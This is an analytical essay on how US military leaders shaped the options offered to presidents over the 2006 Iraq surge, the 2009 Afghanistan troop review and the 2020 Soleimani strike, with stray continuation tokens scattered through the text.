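General George Casey took command of the coalition forces in Iraq in mid-2004. Washington gave him no written goals, so he wrote his own plan, in which American troops would train Iraqi forces, hand over to them and leave as fast as conditions allowed. Bush approved each version of the plan. In February 2006, Sunni insurgents bombed a Shia shrine in Samarra, and killings between Sunni and Shia Arabs brought Iraq to the edge of civil war. Casey's forces tried twice that summer to secure Baghdad, relying on Iraqi units to hold the neighborhoods, but many of those units never turned up.

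Casey later admitted to Payne (2023) that he had given Bush "one option, which was our plan," and that he should have offered several. Payne's study, *Bargaining with the Military*, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and officers.

Casey thought the violence came from a power struggle among Iraqi groups, so more American troops would bring only temporary relief. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, agreed. Abizaid accepted that Shinseki had been right about how many troops were needed after the invasion, but he told the Senate on November 15 that he opposed sending more now, according to SourceWatch's *Troop surge in Iraq*.

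The Joint Chiefs worried more about the state of the army and the Marine Corps, which repeated tours had worn down. If another crisis broke out, the United States might have few troops to send. Time reported that General James Conway, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said the chiefs would support a troop increase if there was "a solid military reason" for it, but not "just adding numbers for the sake of adding numbers."

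By late December, Casey was willing to take about 9,000 more troops, or roughly two brigades, which was also the most the chiefs had originally considered. The United States then had about 135,000 troops in Iraq, and the army was studying increases ranging from one brigade of about 5,000 soldiers to five brigades with nearly 30,000, according to the Washington Times (2006). Bush chose the largest of these increases rather than drifting to a middle option.

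### Where the five brigades came from

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, recalled Bush telling him in the spring of 2006 that the strategy was not working. Bush said in a 2015 interview that he had reached this conclusion by June 12. Hindsight may have simplified his memory. Fred Barnes interviewed Bush for the Washington Examiner about a year after the announcement. The resulting piece, *How Bush Decided on the Surge*, describes mid-June as a brief moment of optimism, with a new Iraqi government in office and al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq dead.

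Bush continued to defer to Casey in public while his staff privately tried to get Casey to change his mind. They sent him about fifty pointed questions. On August 17 Bush hinted at what he wanted, saying of the Iraqi forces, "If they can't do it, we will," but Casey defended his plan.

In October, Hadley gave General Peter Pace, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a study that recommended five more brigades. William Luti, a former navy officer on the NSC staff, had written it. Hadley hoped the military would send the idea back to the White House as its own. Pace already had a group of colonels reviewing the war, whose three main alternatives were to add troops, add advisers, or leave. Hoffman and Crowther write in *Strategic Assessment and Adaptation* that the chiefs never turned this work into a clear alternative for Bush. When a formal review began in November, Hadley told the officials running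 it that they had to give the president the option of a surge.

Jack Keane, a retired general and formerly the army's second-highest officer, was pressing for the same thing from outside. In September he urged Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to send five to eight brigades and concentrate on protecting the people of Baghdad. Rumsfeld was unconvinced. Keane then worked with Frederick Kagan, a military historian at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Their plan, which the Washington Examiner excerpted as *Choosing Victory*, called for a combined total of seven army brigades and Marine regiments.

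Keane made his case to Bush in the Oval Office on December 11. Barry McCaffrey, who had given the estimate of 400,000 troops for Bosnia and had since retired, was also there. He told Bush the idea was a "fool's errand," according to HeraldNet's *Bush holds to Iraq plan*.

Some serving officers also disagreed with their superiors. Lieutenant General David Petraeus was in Kansas revising the army's manual on fighting insurgencies, but for months he had been talking privately with Meghan O'Sullivan, who handled Iraq on the NSC staff. When she asked how many troops he would want if he were in command, he answered, "Everything you can get your hands on." Lieutenant General Raymond Odierno, who became Casey's second-in-command that winter, was also consulting Keane and Petraeus, and told Payne that he "had to be very careful" because he worked for Casey.

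When the Pentagon said one or two brigades would be enough, the White House asked Petraeus, whom Bush had chosen but not yet announced as Casey's replacement. Petraeus said he needed at least five. He would have to carry out the plan, so he had good reason to ask for a large force. Bush was already leaning toward a large increase, and in effect he was choosing which general's estimate to believe.

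Accounts differ on who thought of the surge first. The journalist Thomas Ricks credits Keane and his circle, while Bob Woodward credits Hadley. In the case study *Political Generals in Irregular War* (2009), Snyder, an army major, counts at least thirteen groups that reviewed Iraq policy in 2006 and finds that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Snyder does conclude that the NSC staff and the AEI group together controlled the agenda. By the end, the other participants were arguing for or against the surge instead of comparing a range of plans.

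Control over the options therefore still mattered, but it had passed from the commanders to a rival group. Bush had set the goal of winning, and the group gave him the only developed plan for doing so. Barnes writes that Bush might have adopted another credible plan for victory if he had seen one.

### Winning over the chiefs

On December 13, Bush went to meet the Joint Chiefs in the Tank, their conference room in the Pentagon, instead of summoning them to the White House. To ease the chiefs' doubts, Vice President Dick Cheney opened with questions he and Bush had planned, such as what losing in Iraq would lead to and whether the Iraqi army could stop the killing alone.

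The chiefs said a surge would strain their forces, that civilian agencies were not doing their share, and that Iraqi troops might not show up or might favor the Shia. Bush agreed that strain was a problem but said defeat would strain the military more, and he promised to enlarge the army and the Marine Corps. He also promised more civilians, and a public commitment from Iraq's prime minister that Iraqi troops would take part and treat both sects alike.

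The morning after Bush's speech, the new defense secretary, Robert Gates, recommended adding 65,000 soldiers and 27,000 Marines over five years, according to the American Presidency Project's *Briefing by the Secretary of State, Secretary of Defense, and Chairman*. Of these 92,000, 35,000 came from making temporary increases permanent. The rest would arrive too slowly to relieve the units going to Iraq in 2007, but the promise addressed the chiefs' long-term worry about the size of their forces. In return, the chiefs went along with Bush, though with little enthusiasm.

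Payne regards the meeting as largely staged, because Bush had already made up his mind. Bush later called the meeting a practical move, because he feared that if word got out that the chiefs dissented, Republicans in Congress might feel free to fight him over war funding. After the meeting, he told reporters that the discussion had been "very candid and fruitful," according to the White House's *President Bush Meets with Senior U.S. Defense Officials on Iraq* (2006).

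Bush also replaced Rumsfeld, announcing his departure the day after Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections. Petraeus took over from Casey, whom Bush promoted to army chief of staff to spare him embarrassment. The Pentagon wanted the January speech to offer "up to" five brigades, which would have left room to stop at the two Casey had wanted, but Hadley persuaded Bush to commit to all five.

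### Four ways to avoid an open split

Presidents can legally overrule their officers, but Payne argues that doing so hurts them politically if the public finds out. During the Iraq War, an average of 76 percent of Americans had high confidence in the military and only 40 percent in the presidency. Payne also cites a 2017 study in which military opposition to a proposed use of force lowered public support by as much as 7 percent. The political risk is greatest when officers agree with the president's political opponents, as they did in 2006, when Democratic leaders were calling for troops to start leaving.

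Payne identifies four ways in which presidents try to avoid this damage. They can defer to the officers. They can trade with them, as Bush did when he promised larger forces. They can side-step the officers who object and take advice from others. They can also stack the deck, which means shaping the military's recommendation before it arrives. Payne suggests that the choice depends mainly on how much the president cares and how much he and the officers disagree.

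| | Military's view is close to the president's | Military's view is far from the president's |
|---|---|---|
| President's preference is weak | Trade | Defer |
| President's preference is strong | Stack the deck | Side-step |

Bush used all four. He deferred to Casey until the autumn, though by his own account he no longer believed in the plan. Payne thinks he did so largely because he feared a revolt by the generals before the elections. O'Sullivan thinks Bush wanted to give Casey a fair chance to show that the plan could work, and Hadley says the White House was waiting for the push for a review to come from the field. Any of these motives could explain the delay, but Bush acted within weeks of the vote, which supports Payne's view.

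The table is harder to judge because Payne derived it from the war it describes and leaves testing it to later research. It does fit Barack Obama's decision on Iraq in 2011, when he, like Bush, got around the senior officers with the help of another general. Mullen, by then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the White House that keeping fewer than 10,000 troops in Iraq risked failure. Obama's aides turned to Mullen's deputy, General James Cartwright, and settled on a package of about 3,500 troops plus 1,500 on rotation. The package reflected some of Cartwright's ideas, but in the end all the troops left.

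Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, concludes that Bush's mixture of pressure and persuasion worked better than simply following his commanders or overruling them would have. Feaver argues that there would have been no surge if Bush had followed them, and that overruling them, as Cohen's followers might have advised, could have caused a revolt of the generals that destroyed the political support the surge needed.

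Feaver was on Bush's NSC staff during the review, so he is defending a process he helped to run. Ricks attacked the article. *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes the article as essentially about who gets credit for the surge and whether elected civilians or officers should make the big decisions. Another post there, *Social Science and Bush Policy Towards Iraq* (2011), objects that explaining one decision reveals little about how presidents usually behave when they deploy troops.

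The revolt that Feaver thinks Bush avoided is also hypothetical. The chiefs might have complied with a direct order in June, and a supporter of Cohen could say that Bush's tact wasted half a year. Defenders of military autonomy can point out that Petraeus, Odierno and Keane were as professional as the men they disagreed with. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, doubts that the persuasion worked at all. Citing Woodward, he says the uniformed military undermined Bush's decision after he made it.

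### What made the outside option possible, and what it cost

Bush had months to look for another plan, while Kennedy had days to decide about the missiles in Cuba. The existing policy was also visibly failing. In December 2006 the Pentagon reported an average of 960 attacks a week, the most since its reports began in 2005. This made continuing the policy look like a bad fallback, and Casey's two brigades would have changed it only slightly.

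Above all, Bush had allies who could turn a preference into a military plan. When George Ball argued in 1965 for leaving Vietnam, he had no detailed plan and no general to vouch for one. Carl Kaysen had a plan for a smaller nuclear attack in 1961, but the officers who would have had to develop it opposed it. Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst who was at the December 11 meeting, told Payne that the NSC staff lacked Keane's military expertise and Keane lacked an official position, so each needed the other. Bush also faced no more elections, which made the political risk easier to bear.

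Violence in Iraq fell sharply from mid-2007, and by July 2008 it was at its lowest since early 2004. But Sunni tribes had begun turning against al-Qaeda before the surge, and a large Shia militia declared a ceasefire in August 2007. Scholars still dispute how much of the decline was due to the extra troops, to these changes, or to earlier killings and expulsions that had separated Sunni and Shia neighborhoods (Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, *Correspondence*).

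The slow approach did harm in Iraq. More than 3,400 civilians died in Baghdad in July 2006 alone, a month after Bush says he had given up on the existing strategy. Nobody knows how many lives an earlier change of strategy would have saved.

It also damaged trust among the officers. General Peter Schoomaker, the army's chief of staff, asked what Keane was doing in the White House "when we can't see the President." Casey told Keane that Keane was promoting a policy he was not accountable for. Casey's complaint was fair, because he and the chiefs, not Keane, would have had to answer for a failure. Officers and officials remembered the episode when they argued over troops for Afghanistan in 2009.

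The chiefs were right to warn about strain. In the surge's second year, Casey, by then running the army, said the surge had "sucked all of the flexibility out of the system," the Center for American Progress reported.

Choosing an option his commanders had not offered also left Bush dependent on a new general, Petraeus. Bush and Gates agreed that any proposal to start bringing the surge troops home would have to come from Petraeus, whose word now carried more weight with the public than the president's. Gates spent months in 2007 nudging him toward a modest withdrawal that autumn. In one of these talks Petraeus told him, "You know, I could make your life miserable," which Gates took as a threat. Petraeus eventually recommended a schedule close to the one Gates wanted, with the last surge units leaving by July 2008.

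## Afghanistan, 2009: the review in which Obama said he had been given one option

In two decisions in 2009, Barack Obama raised the number of American troops in Afghanistan from under 40,000 to nearly 100,000. He made the first with almost no debate, and the second after a review that lasted most of the autumn. The troops were fighting the Taliban, an Islamist movement that had sheltered al-Qaeda until American forces drove the Taliban from power in 2001. By 2009 the Taliban was regaining territory, while al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding across the border in Pakistan.

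Several people from the dispute over Iraq now held senior posts. General David Petraeus headed Central Command, Robert Gates had stayed on as defense secretary, and Admiral Mike Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Woodward (2010) gives the fullest account of what they told Obama, but he doesn't name most of his more than 100 sources, so readers often can't tell who supplied a quotation.

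### A goal set in March

Soon after taking office, Obama asked Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, for a quick review of the war. Hoffman and Crowther find that the National Security Council did not debate Riedel's results or scrutinize the troop increase that went with them. They put the increase at 17,000, while Woodward gives 21,000, which includes 4,000 trainers.

Obama announced the new strategy in late March. Hoffman and Crowther describe its goal as a compromise between a full campaign against the Taliban and the narrower aim of keeping al-Qaeda from returning. The White House then chose the larger aim. According to Woodward, on July 17 it sent the Pentagon a 40-page plan in which a key part of the mission was to "defeat the extremist insurgency." Defeating an insurgency across a whole country takes far more troops than keeping out a terrorist group, so civilians had set the more demanding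 goal before any officer worked out how many troops it would need.

In May, Gates replaced the commander in Afghanistan with General Stanley McChrystal, who had spent years running counterterrorism raids. Gates gave him 60 days to assess the war and report what he needed. McChrystal took this as an invitation to ask for more troops if he needed them, though he later said he had not expected to.

### The assessment and the leak

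McChrystal sent his assessment to Washington on August 30. Outside scholars had helped with it, including Frederick Kagan, who had written the plan for the Iraq surge with Jack Keane. McChrystal recommended counterinsurgency, which meant using troops to protect the population and build up the Afghan government instead of mainly killing insurgents. He wrote that Washington should not send more resources without a new strategy, but also that "inadequate resources will likely result in failure."

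The assessment contained no troop number. Mullen had advised McChrystal to send the number separately, because both men feared that readers would turn straight to it and skip the argument for it.

Someone gave the document to Woodward, and the Washington Post published his article about it on September 21. The Pentagon had supplied a declassified version after talks with the newspaper. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak, but it hurt Obama's position because the public knew that his commander predicted failure without more troops. In terms of the referendum model, the leak made the fallback look worse before the president had seen the proposal.

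### How the planners reached 40,000

McChrystal had told his staff that any request would have to "show the math." *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand, 2013) reconstructs the calculation from interviews with the planners. Brand was the command's historian in Kabul and clearly admires the planners' work, but he describes it in enough detail for readers to check it.

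The planners used the army's counterinsurgency manual, which recommended 20 to 25 soldiers and police for every 1,000 people. They applied the lower ratio to a population of 24 million and got a requirement of 480,000. Afghan and foreign forces together numbered about 200,000, which left a shortfall of about 280,000.

No one could close that gap within a year, so the planners asked how many troops could arrive in time to matter. McChrystal knew from his talks with Gates, Mullen and Petraeus that he had to show progress within 12 to 18 months. With its poor roads and lack of bases, Afghanistan could absorb only about one new combat brigade every three months. The planners settled on four brigades, or about 32,000 troops, and added 11,000 trainers, engineers, aircrews and other support troops, for a total of 43,000, which most accounts round to 40,000.

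They also estimated the risk at different force levels. They ranked each district by its importance and the strength of its insurgency, then assigned up to 25 troops per 1,000 people in the worst districts and 5 per 1,000 in the quietest.

| Total Afghan and foreign forces | Forces per 1,000 people | Increase needed | Planners' risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235,000 | 10 | about 35,000 | High |
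| 328,000 | 14 | about 130,000 | Medium |
| 480,000 | 20 | about 280,000 | Low |

By this calculation, 43,000 more troops would barely have moved the war out of the high-risk category. Yet when McChrystal briefed Mullen and Petraeus in Germany on September 25, he labeled that option moderate risk. According to Brand, the calculation left out newly trained Afghan units, and McChrystal and his planners judged the risk to be lower than the ratios implied. The label came from that judgment, which may have been right, rather than from the calculation.

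The planners assumed that a district with enough troops would become secure over time, and that commanders would fight the right kind of war there. They expected Afghan forces to grow to about 400,000 by 2014, so foreign troops would only need to fill a temporary gap. The historical support for their ratio was mixed. One study they used gave figures from 5 per 1,000 in Japan after the Second World War to 21 per 1,000 in Kosovo. They cited the Kosovo figure, where NATO troops were policing a peace.

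A second calculation seemed to confirm the first. Commanders in each region worked out how many troops they needed, and their requests came to about 45,000. The planners found the match reassuring, but they had told the commanders to ask for the bare minimum because troops were scarce. Both totals also happened to equal what could be shipped in about a year, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

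The request was large mainly because the goal was ambitious, and there is little sign that the staff padded it. Estimates of Afghanistan's population ran as high as 33 million, which would have raised the requirement to 660,000. Colonel Derek Miller, who led the work, preferred the lowest estimate, partly so that nobody could accuse him of choosing a population figure to get more troops.

Obama did probe one of the assumptions. At a meeting that autumn he asked how likely the Afghans were to produce 400,000 capable soldiers and police. McChrystal could not answer at two meetings, and then called the risk moderate for the army and high for the police. Obama replied that the presentation "strains credulity", refused to approve the target and asked for yearly goals instead. Doubts about the Afghan forces should also have raised doubts about the request for American troops, because the planners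 were counting on those forces to take over from the Americans.

### Three levels, and a gap between them

In early August, McChrystal's staff had six options, including one with few new combat troops. By late September, McChrystal had cut the list to three to keep the choice simple. Sources differ on the numbers.

| Source | Smallest | Recommended | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward | 10,000 to 11,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 |
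| Hoffman and Crowther | 8,500 | 40,000 | 85,000 |
| Brand | 11,000 | about 43,000 | Eight brigades plus 11,000 support troops |

Woodward read the 11-page request, so his figures are the best guide to what McChrystal wrote. Some other accounts give 80,000 troops for the largest option. According to Brand, McChrystal labeled the smallest option high risk and the recommended one moderate. He rated the largest as moderate for at least the first year, falling gradually to low after three years.

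The smallest option consisted mostly of trainers and support troops and added no combat brigades. The largest was hardly a real choice, because almost nobody involved thought Obama could politically send eight brigades. Petraeus had suggested adding it because the staff had been calling the four-brigade plan "fully resourced," which was misleading when they had calculated that 480,000 troops and police were needed. Because only one brigade could arrive every three months, the two larger options would have been identical for the first year.

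Some of Obama's staff called this a "Goldilocks" list, with two throwaway options around the one the officers wanted. Brand's account suggests a more innocent reason for including the largest option: the planners thought it was not their job to leave out a militarily sound plan because it might be unpopular. Either way, the 40,000 option became the middle one, where the compromise effect would tend to help it, and no option remained between 11,000 and 43,000 troops.

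### Different numbers or different goals

Obama and his advisers met nine times that autumn, for about 25 hours in total. He pressed them to say what the war was for. On September 30 he asked whether the danger from al-Qaeda could be separated from the danger from the Taliban. Vice President Joe Biden asked whether the Afghan Taliban wanted to attack the United States, and Peter Lavoy, a senior intelligence analyst, said there was no evidence that they did. There was also no sign that al-Qaeda was moving back from Pakistan, though Lavoy thought it would return if Pakistan became too dangerous and the Taliban retook Afghanistan.

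These answers mattered because McChrystal's three options all had the same purpose. They offered different amounts of counterinsurgency, so a president who doubted that the United States needed to beat the Taliban could not express that doubt by choosing a smaller number of troops. Hoffman and Crowther write that Obama wanted options that differed in approach as well as troop numbers. Three proposals from outside McChrystal's command came closer to this.

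| Proposal | Main aim | Extra US troops | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal | Protect the population and defeat the insurgency | 40,000 | Depends on a corrupt Afghan government |
| Biden | Keep al-Qaeda from attacking the United States | Few or none | Could lose the bases and informants that raids need |
| Eikenberry | Put more effort into Pakistan, and study the options further | None for the time being | Might not save the Afghan government |
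| Cartwright | Disrupt the Taliban and train Afghan forces | About 20,000 | Could make enemies without protecting anyone |

Biden wanted to rely on counterterrorism, meaning precise attacks by special forces and drones on individuals and small groups. McChrystal answered that such attacks depend on intelligence, which troops gather by living among villagers. Petraeus added that American forces had killed al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq in 2006, but the violence there had kept rising. Biden replied that the 68,000 Americans already committed to Afghanistan could collect the intelligence. Hoffman and Crowther side with the officers on this point, arguing that Biden's approach would have pulled Americans back toward Kabul and away from the areas that mattered most.

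McChrystal's opinion carried weight because he had more experience of counterterrorism raids than almost anyone and no professional reason to belittle them. But he also stated it in public while Obama was still deciding. When someone asked him after a speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London on October 1 whether a smaller effort aimed at terrorists could succeed, he said, "The short answer is: No."

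James Jones, the national security adviser and a retired Marine general, told Mullen that the speech was either "insubordination or stupid." Obama told Gates and Mullen that it had put him in a box. Mullen answered that it was unintentional and would not happen again. McChrystal admitted to Petraeus that he had made a mistake. Mullen had told McChrystal to accept the invitation but had warned him to be careful.

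Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, opposed the request. In a secret cable in November, he argued that more American troops would make the Afghans more dependent and draw the United States deeper into a war that military force alone could not win. He also doubted that President Hamid Karzai, who had just won an election marred by fraud, was an adequate partner. In a second cable, he suggested that a panel of civilian and military experts study the full range of options until the end of the year, a deadline Petraeus considered absurdly late.

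The White House had asked for Eikenberry's arguments. Woodward says Thomas Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, made the request, while Hoffman and Crowther say Jones asked for the cable. Eikenberry did not show the cable to McChrystal first, which angered Mullen. It soon leaked to the press, so leaks during the review hurt the officers as well as the president.

### The option the chairman tried to stop

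Biden's idea had no military plan behind it. Lieutenant General Douglas Lute, who handled Afghanistan on the NSC staff, tried to get the Pentagon to develop one. Gates passed the request to McChrystal, who sent back two pages saying the idea would not work. Brand writes that McChrystal's planners studied the idea before rejecting it, but a two-page answer gave the White House little to examine.

Biden then turned to General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, and said that he was not a military man and needed detailed analysis and numbers. Cartwright promised to provide them.

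Cartwright doubted that 40,000 more troops would achieve what McChrystal hoped. Troops protecting one area could not pursue insurgents elsewhere, and the Taliban could rest and rearm across the open border with Pakistan. He proposed sending 10,000 special forces to hunt the Taliban and 10,000 trainers to prepare Afghans to hold areas that were already secure. Biden saw this as a way to prove that counterinsurgency worked in some places before committing to it everywhere. Hoffman and Crowther instead describe the plan as 20,000 to 25,000 troops who would mostly protect the population. The disagreement suggests that few people saw a finished version.

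Mullen did not want the White House to discuss the plan, and he told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Cartwright replied that he was not in the business of withholding options. The law supported him, because any member of the Joint Chiefs may give the president independent advice and the chairman has to present a dissenting view along with his own. Jones thought Cartwright had gone around the chain of command but was also appalled by Mullen's inflexibility. Obama settled the matter by ordering Gates and Mullen to present the option.

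Obama had now added an option to the officers' list, as George W. Bush had done for Iraq. Petraeus had wanted to carry out Bush's option, but Obama had no commander who believed in his, only an officer who could write the plan.

### How the war game ruled it out

Mullen presented the 20,000-troop option without enthusiasm at the eighth meeting, on November 11. Petraeus argued strongly against it. He said ordinary brigades would stir up enemies as they moved through an area, then leave without protecting anyone. Precise raids needed helicopters, surveillance and intelligence teams, which were too scarce to support a whole brigade. In Iraq he had used a specially equipped battalion for these raids, and it could send out only a few hundred soldiers at a time.

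This was a serious military objection. Petraeus also cited an October war game called Poignant Vision as evidence that 20,000 troops would not be enough. According to Woodward, this claim was highly misleading because the exercise had been mostly discussion and could not support that conclusion.

Obama asked whether 20,000 troops was "not really a viable option." Gates, Mullen, Petraeus and McChrystal all said that many could not accomplish the mission, which Jones had defined that day as denying the Taliban the ability to threaten the Afghan state. Obama said he would accept their answer if they had war-gamed it.

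Cartwright and Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, could have corrected the claim, but both were absent. Blair was one of the few people able to check what the officers told the president, but White House staff had dropped him from the remaining sessions because Jones thought he was giving too much policy advice.

Biden later looked into the war game and told Obama that the claims about it were "bullshit." Obama told Woodward that he had not based his decisions on any particular war game. That may be true of his final choice, but the claims about the war game had helped end discussion of the only smaller military plan in front of him.

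The officers had also tested Cartwright's plan against a goal that favored their own plan. A force of 20,000 might well have been too small to protect the Afghan state, but the officers' verdict did not show whether it was enough to keep al-Qaeda out of the country.

### November 11

Mullen presented four options that day. The first was 85,000 troops, which he said was impossible because the forces did not exist. The second was McChrystal's 40,000. The third, Option 2A, came from a memo by Gates and called for 30,000 to 35,000 troops in three brigades, with NATO allies supplying a fourth. The last was Cartwright's 20,000.

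Obama noticed that Option 2A let him wait until December 2010 to decide on a fourth American brigade. He asked whether it was the 40,000-troop plan without its last brigade, and McChrystal said yes. The largest and smallest options had been ruled out, so the two that remained were versions of the same plan, and Obama complained that he had one option. He had asked the Joint Chiefs for three options about ten days earlier.

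Obama was at least as unhappy about the schedule. A chart showed American forces climbing to 108,000 over 15 months and taking until about 2015 to return to 68,000. He pointed out that his successor would inherit more troops in Afghanistan than he had inherited. He also asked why the officers wanted more than a year to send the reinforcements when they had told him the war might be lost within a year.

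Obama told his advisers to have the troops arrive sooner and leave sooner. Petraeus said he thought they could all be there by the middle of 2010, then asked his logistics staff how to do it. The last troops arrived by September 2010. That was close to the pace planners had assumed all along for three brigades, so Obama's pressure probably changed the promised schedule more than the actual one.

The idea of an exit date came partly from Gates. He suggested at the same meeting that American forces could begin thinning out after 18 to 24 months, which would put the Afghan government on notice. Officers generally dislike such dates because an enemy can wait for the troops to leave. Obama saw this risk too, but thought neither the public nor Congress would support an open-ended war.

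Gates told Obama that the Pentagon owed him another option. Afterward, Lute warned Mullen that the president was serious and expected a paper. Three days later the Joint Chiefs produced a revised chart showing that withdrawals might begin in 2012 if four conditions held. One was that the Taliban's sanctuaries in Pakistan would be gone or badly weakened. Nothing in the review had suggested that these conditions were likely to be met.

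Obama complained to his aides that the military was "really cooking the thing in the direction that they wanted." He predicted that he would end up choosing between 40,000 troops and 36,000. In the end he helped design the option, and told Woodward that he had been more involved than was probably typical for a president.

### The terms sheet

Obama put his decision into a six-page memorandum dated November 29, 2009, which went out in Jones's name. Woodward reprints the memorandum and calls it the terms sheet. On December 1, Obama announced the main points in a speech at the military academy at West Point.

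Obama approved 30,000 more troops, to arrive in the first half of 2010. Gates could add about 10 percent for support needs. The NSC would review progress in December 2010, and in July 2011 American forces would begin handing over to the Afghans and leaving. The whole effort would cost about $113 billion a year for as long as nearly 100,000 Americans were there.

The goal was now to deny al-Qaeda a safe haven and the Taliban the ability to overthrow the government. Defeating the Taliban was no longer required. The memorandum described the approach as "not fully resourced counterinsurgency or nation building." Obama asked each of his senior advisers whether they supported the decision, and they said they did. This made it harder for anyone to claim later that they had misunderstood him or wanted something else.

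Hoffman and Crowther find contradictions in the orders. Obama had narrowed the mission, but he still told the military to reverse the Taliban's momentum, keep it out of the main population centers and build up the Afghan army, all in less time. Those are the tasks of a broad counterinsurgency campaign, so a commander who preferred McChrystal's original plan could find most of it in the new one.

The officers also got nearly all the troops they had asked for. Gates's reserve of 3,000 and the roughly 5,000 troops and trainers expected from NATO brought the total to about 38,000. According to the memorandum, the plan was based on Option 2A and would give McChrystal more troops earlier than the option he had recommended.

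The deadline was Obama's main gain, but he left the pace of withdrawal open. Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's top civilian policy official, said publicly that he would set the pace later, based on conditions in Afghanistan. Some reports suggest that commanders agreed to the date because they expected to show enough progress to win an extension.

McChrystal resigned before he could test this, after Rolling Stone quoted disrespectful remarks by his staff in June 2010. Obama replaced him with Petraeus. The additional troops pushed the Taliban back in the southern provinces of Helmand and Kandahar, where most of the heavy fighting took place. In Marja, a district in Helmand, attacks fell from almost 1,600 in 2011 to 782 in 2012. Across the country, the number of Americans killed in action rose from 311 in 2009 to 499 in 2010.

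Karzai's government did not become much more capable or less corrupt, and Hoffman and Crowther concede that Eikenberry may have been right about it. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021. Both outcomes count against the hope that a temporary surge would give the Afghan state time to stand on its own, but they do not show that Cartwright's or Biden's plan would have done better.

### Did the officers steer Obama?

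The case that military leaders manipulated the review is strongest on the option to send 20,000 troops. Mullen tried to keep it from the White House, and to discredit it, Petraeus used a war game that had not tested it properly. Mullen also included an option to send 85,000 troops in the final list after everyone had agreed that those troops were unavailable. Hoffman and Crowther, writing for the military's own university, conclude that the military did not give Obama a range of options.

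The case is much weaker on the 40,000 figure. McChrystal had not expected to ask for more troops, Gates had invited him to say what he needed, and some of his planners' choices lowered the total. McChrystal also took unusual care to keep the number secret. He had five copies printed, each worded slightly differently so that investigators could trace a leak. Rounded figures reached the press anyway, but Brand reports that nobody accused McChrystal's staff of leaking them.

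Obama suspected a coordinated campaign and told aides that the officers were "leaking it to trap us." Mullen denied this to Obama's face, and Gates has also denied it. Hoffman and Crowther agree that there was no deliberate campaign, but they find that the stream of public statements made people less candid in the meetings. Rosa Brooks, who worked for Flournoy at the time, describes distrust on both sides. It is hard to tell from the outside whether several officers have agreed to push a plan or each sincerely believes in it and keeps saying so.

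The disagreement was not simply between officers and civilians. Gates, Flournoy and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, all supported a large increase. Clinton thought more troops would strengthen the Afghan government and help diplomacy. Cartwright and Eikenberry, who resisted the request, were a serving general and a retired one. If Obama had refused the increase, he would have overruled his two most senior cabinet members on the war as well as his commanders.

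After meeting McChrystal in October, Obama also told aides that what they got from the military had a lot to do with what he and Gates had asked for. The White House had ordered the Pentagon to defeat the insurgency, and McChrystal had calculated what that would take. When Obama lowered the goal in November, the force planned for the earlier goal shrank by only a quarter.

The political scientist Kevin Marsh, in a 2014 study, reads the outcome as a political compromise. The terms fit that reading well, since the officers got most of their troops, Biden got a narrower goal, Gates got a version of his own option, and Obama got a date. By early November, according to Brand, the White House was considering about 40,000 troops, 30,000, or 20,000 to 25,000. Obama, who had rejected the officers' list of options, chose the middle figure of 30,000.

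Obama had the most influence on questions he could judge for himself. He could see from a chart that the troops would stay too long, and he knew better than any general how long Congress would pay for the war. But he accepted the officers' judgment on whether 20,000 soldiers would be enough, because he could not work that out alone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had real authority over the schedule and the goal, but much less over the size of the force.

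Some options were missing for reasons that had little to do with the officers. Hoffman and Crowther find little evidence that anyone developed a different political strategy, such as sending aid directly to local governments when Karzai refused to reform. Withdrawal was the only course that Obama himself ruled out. His advisers therefore debated how many troops to add without a comparable estimate of the consequences of leaving.

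## Iran, 2020 and 2026: an extreme option that was chosen, and a chairman who avoids recommending

Mullen took little risk when he listed 85,000 troops for Afghanistan, because almost nobody expected Obama to send them. In January 2020, Donald Trump chose to kill Major General Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander, an option that, by some accounts, the Pentagon had also expected the president to refuse. Trump went to war with Iran in February 2026, after his top military adviser had described the risks but declined to say whether he should go to war.

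### Why killing Soleimani was on the list

On December 27, 2019, a rocket attack on an Iraqi base killed an American contractor. The next day, officials gave Trump a list of responses that included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The list also included killing Soleimani. According to a New York Times report that Firstpost republished, the Pentagon added that option "mainly to make other options seem reasonable." The report's sources for this claim were unnamed officials.

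Trump at first rejected the option of killing Soleimani and chose to strike the militias instead. American airstrikes hit five sites in Iraq and Syria and killed about two dozen fighters. Militia members and other protesters then attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, and aides said Trump worried that doing nothing would look weak. He decided to kill Soleimani, which stunned senior Pentagon officials. On January 3, an American drone fired missiles at Soleimani's convoy at Baghdad airport.

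If this was a throwaway option, it worked on December 28, when Trump chose a milder one. It failed a few days later because it was still available when the milder option seemed to have made things worse. The compromise effect is also only a tendency, and some people choose the extreme option anyway.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper denied that the Pentagon listed options this way. "We didn't put any option on the table that we didn't believe in," he told reporters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon vigorously defends Trump's decision to kill top Iranian general*. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they had considered the risks and had compelling intelligence that Soleimani was about to attack. One official told the Times that the intelligence was thin. Milley's spokeswoman said some of the newspaper's other sources had made false characterizations,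 but did not say which ones.

Esper was unlikely to admit to a failed maneuver days after the killing, but his memoir gives a more specific explanation. According to The Dispatch, he writes that Trump was angry that the first strikes had spared Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Trump's advisers then met at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida resort, and made a contingency plan to kill Soleimani if Iran escalated. By this account, the option was a serious plan, and the embassy attack could have met its condition.

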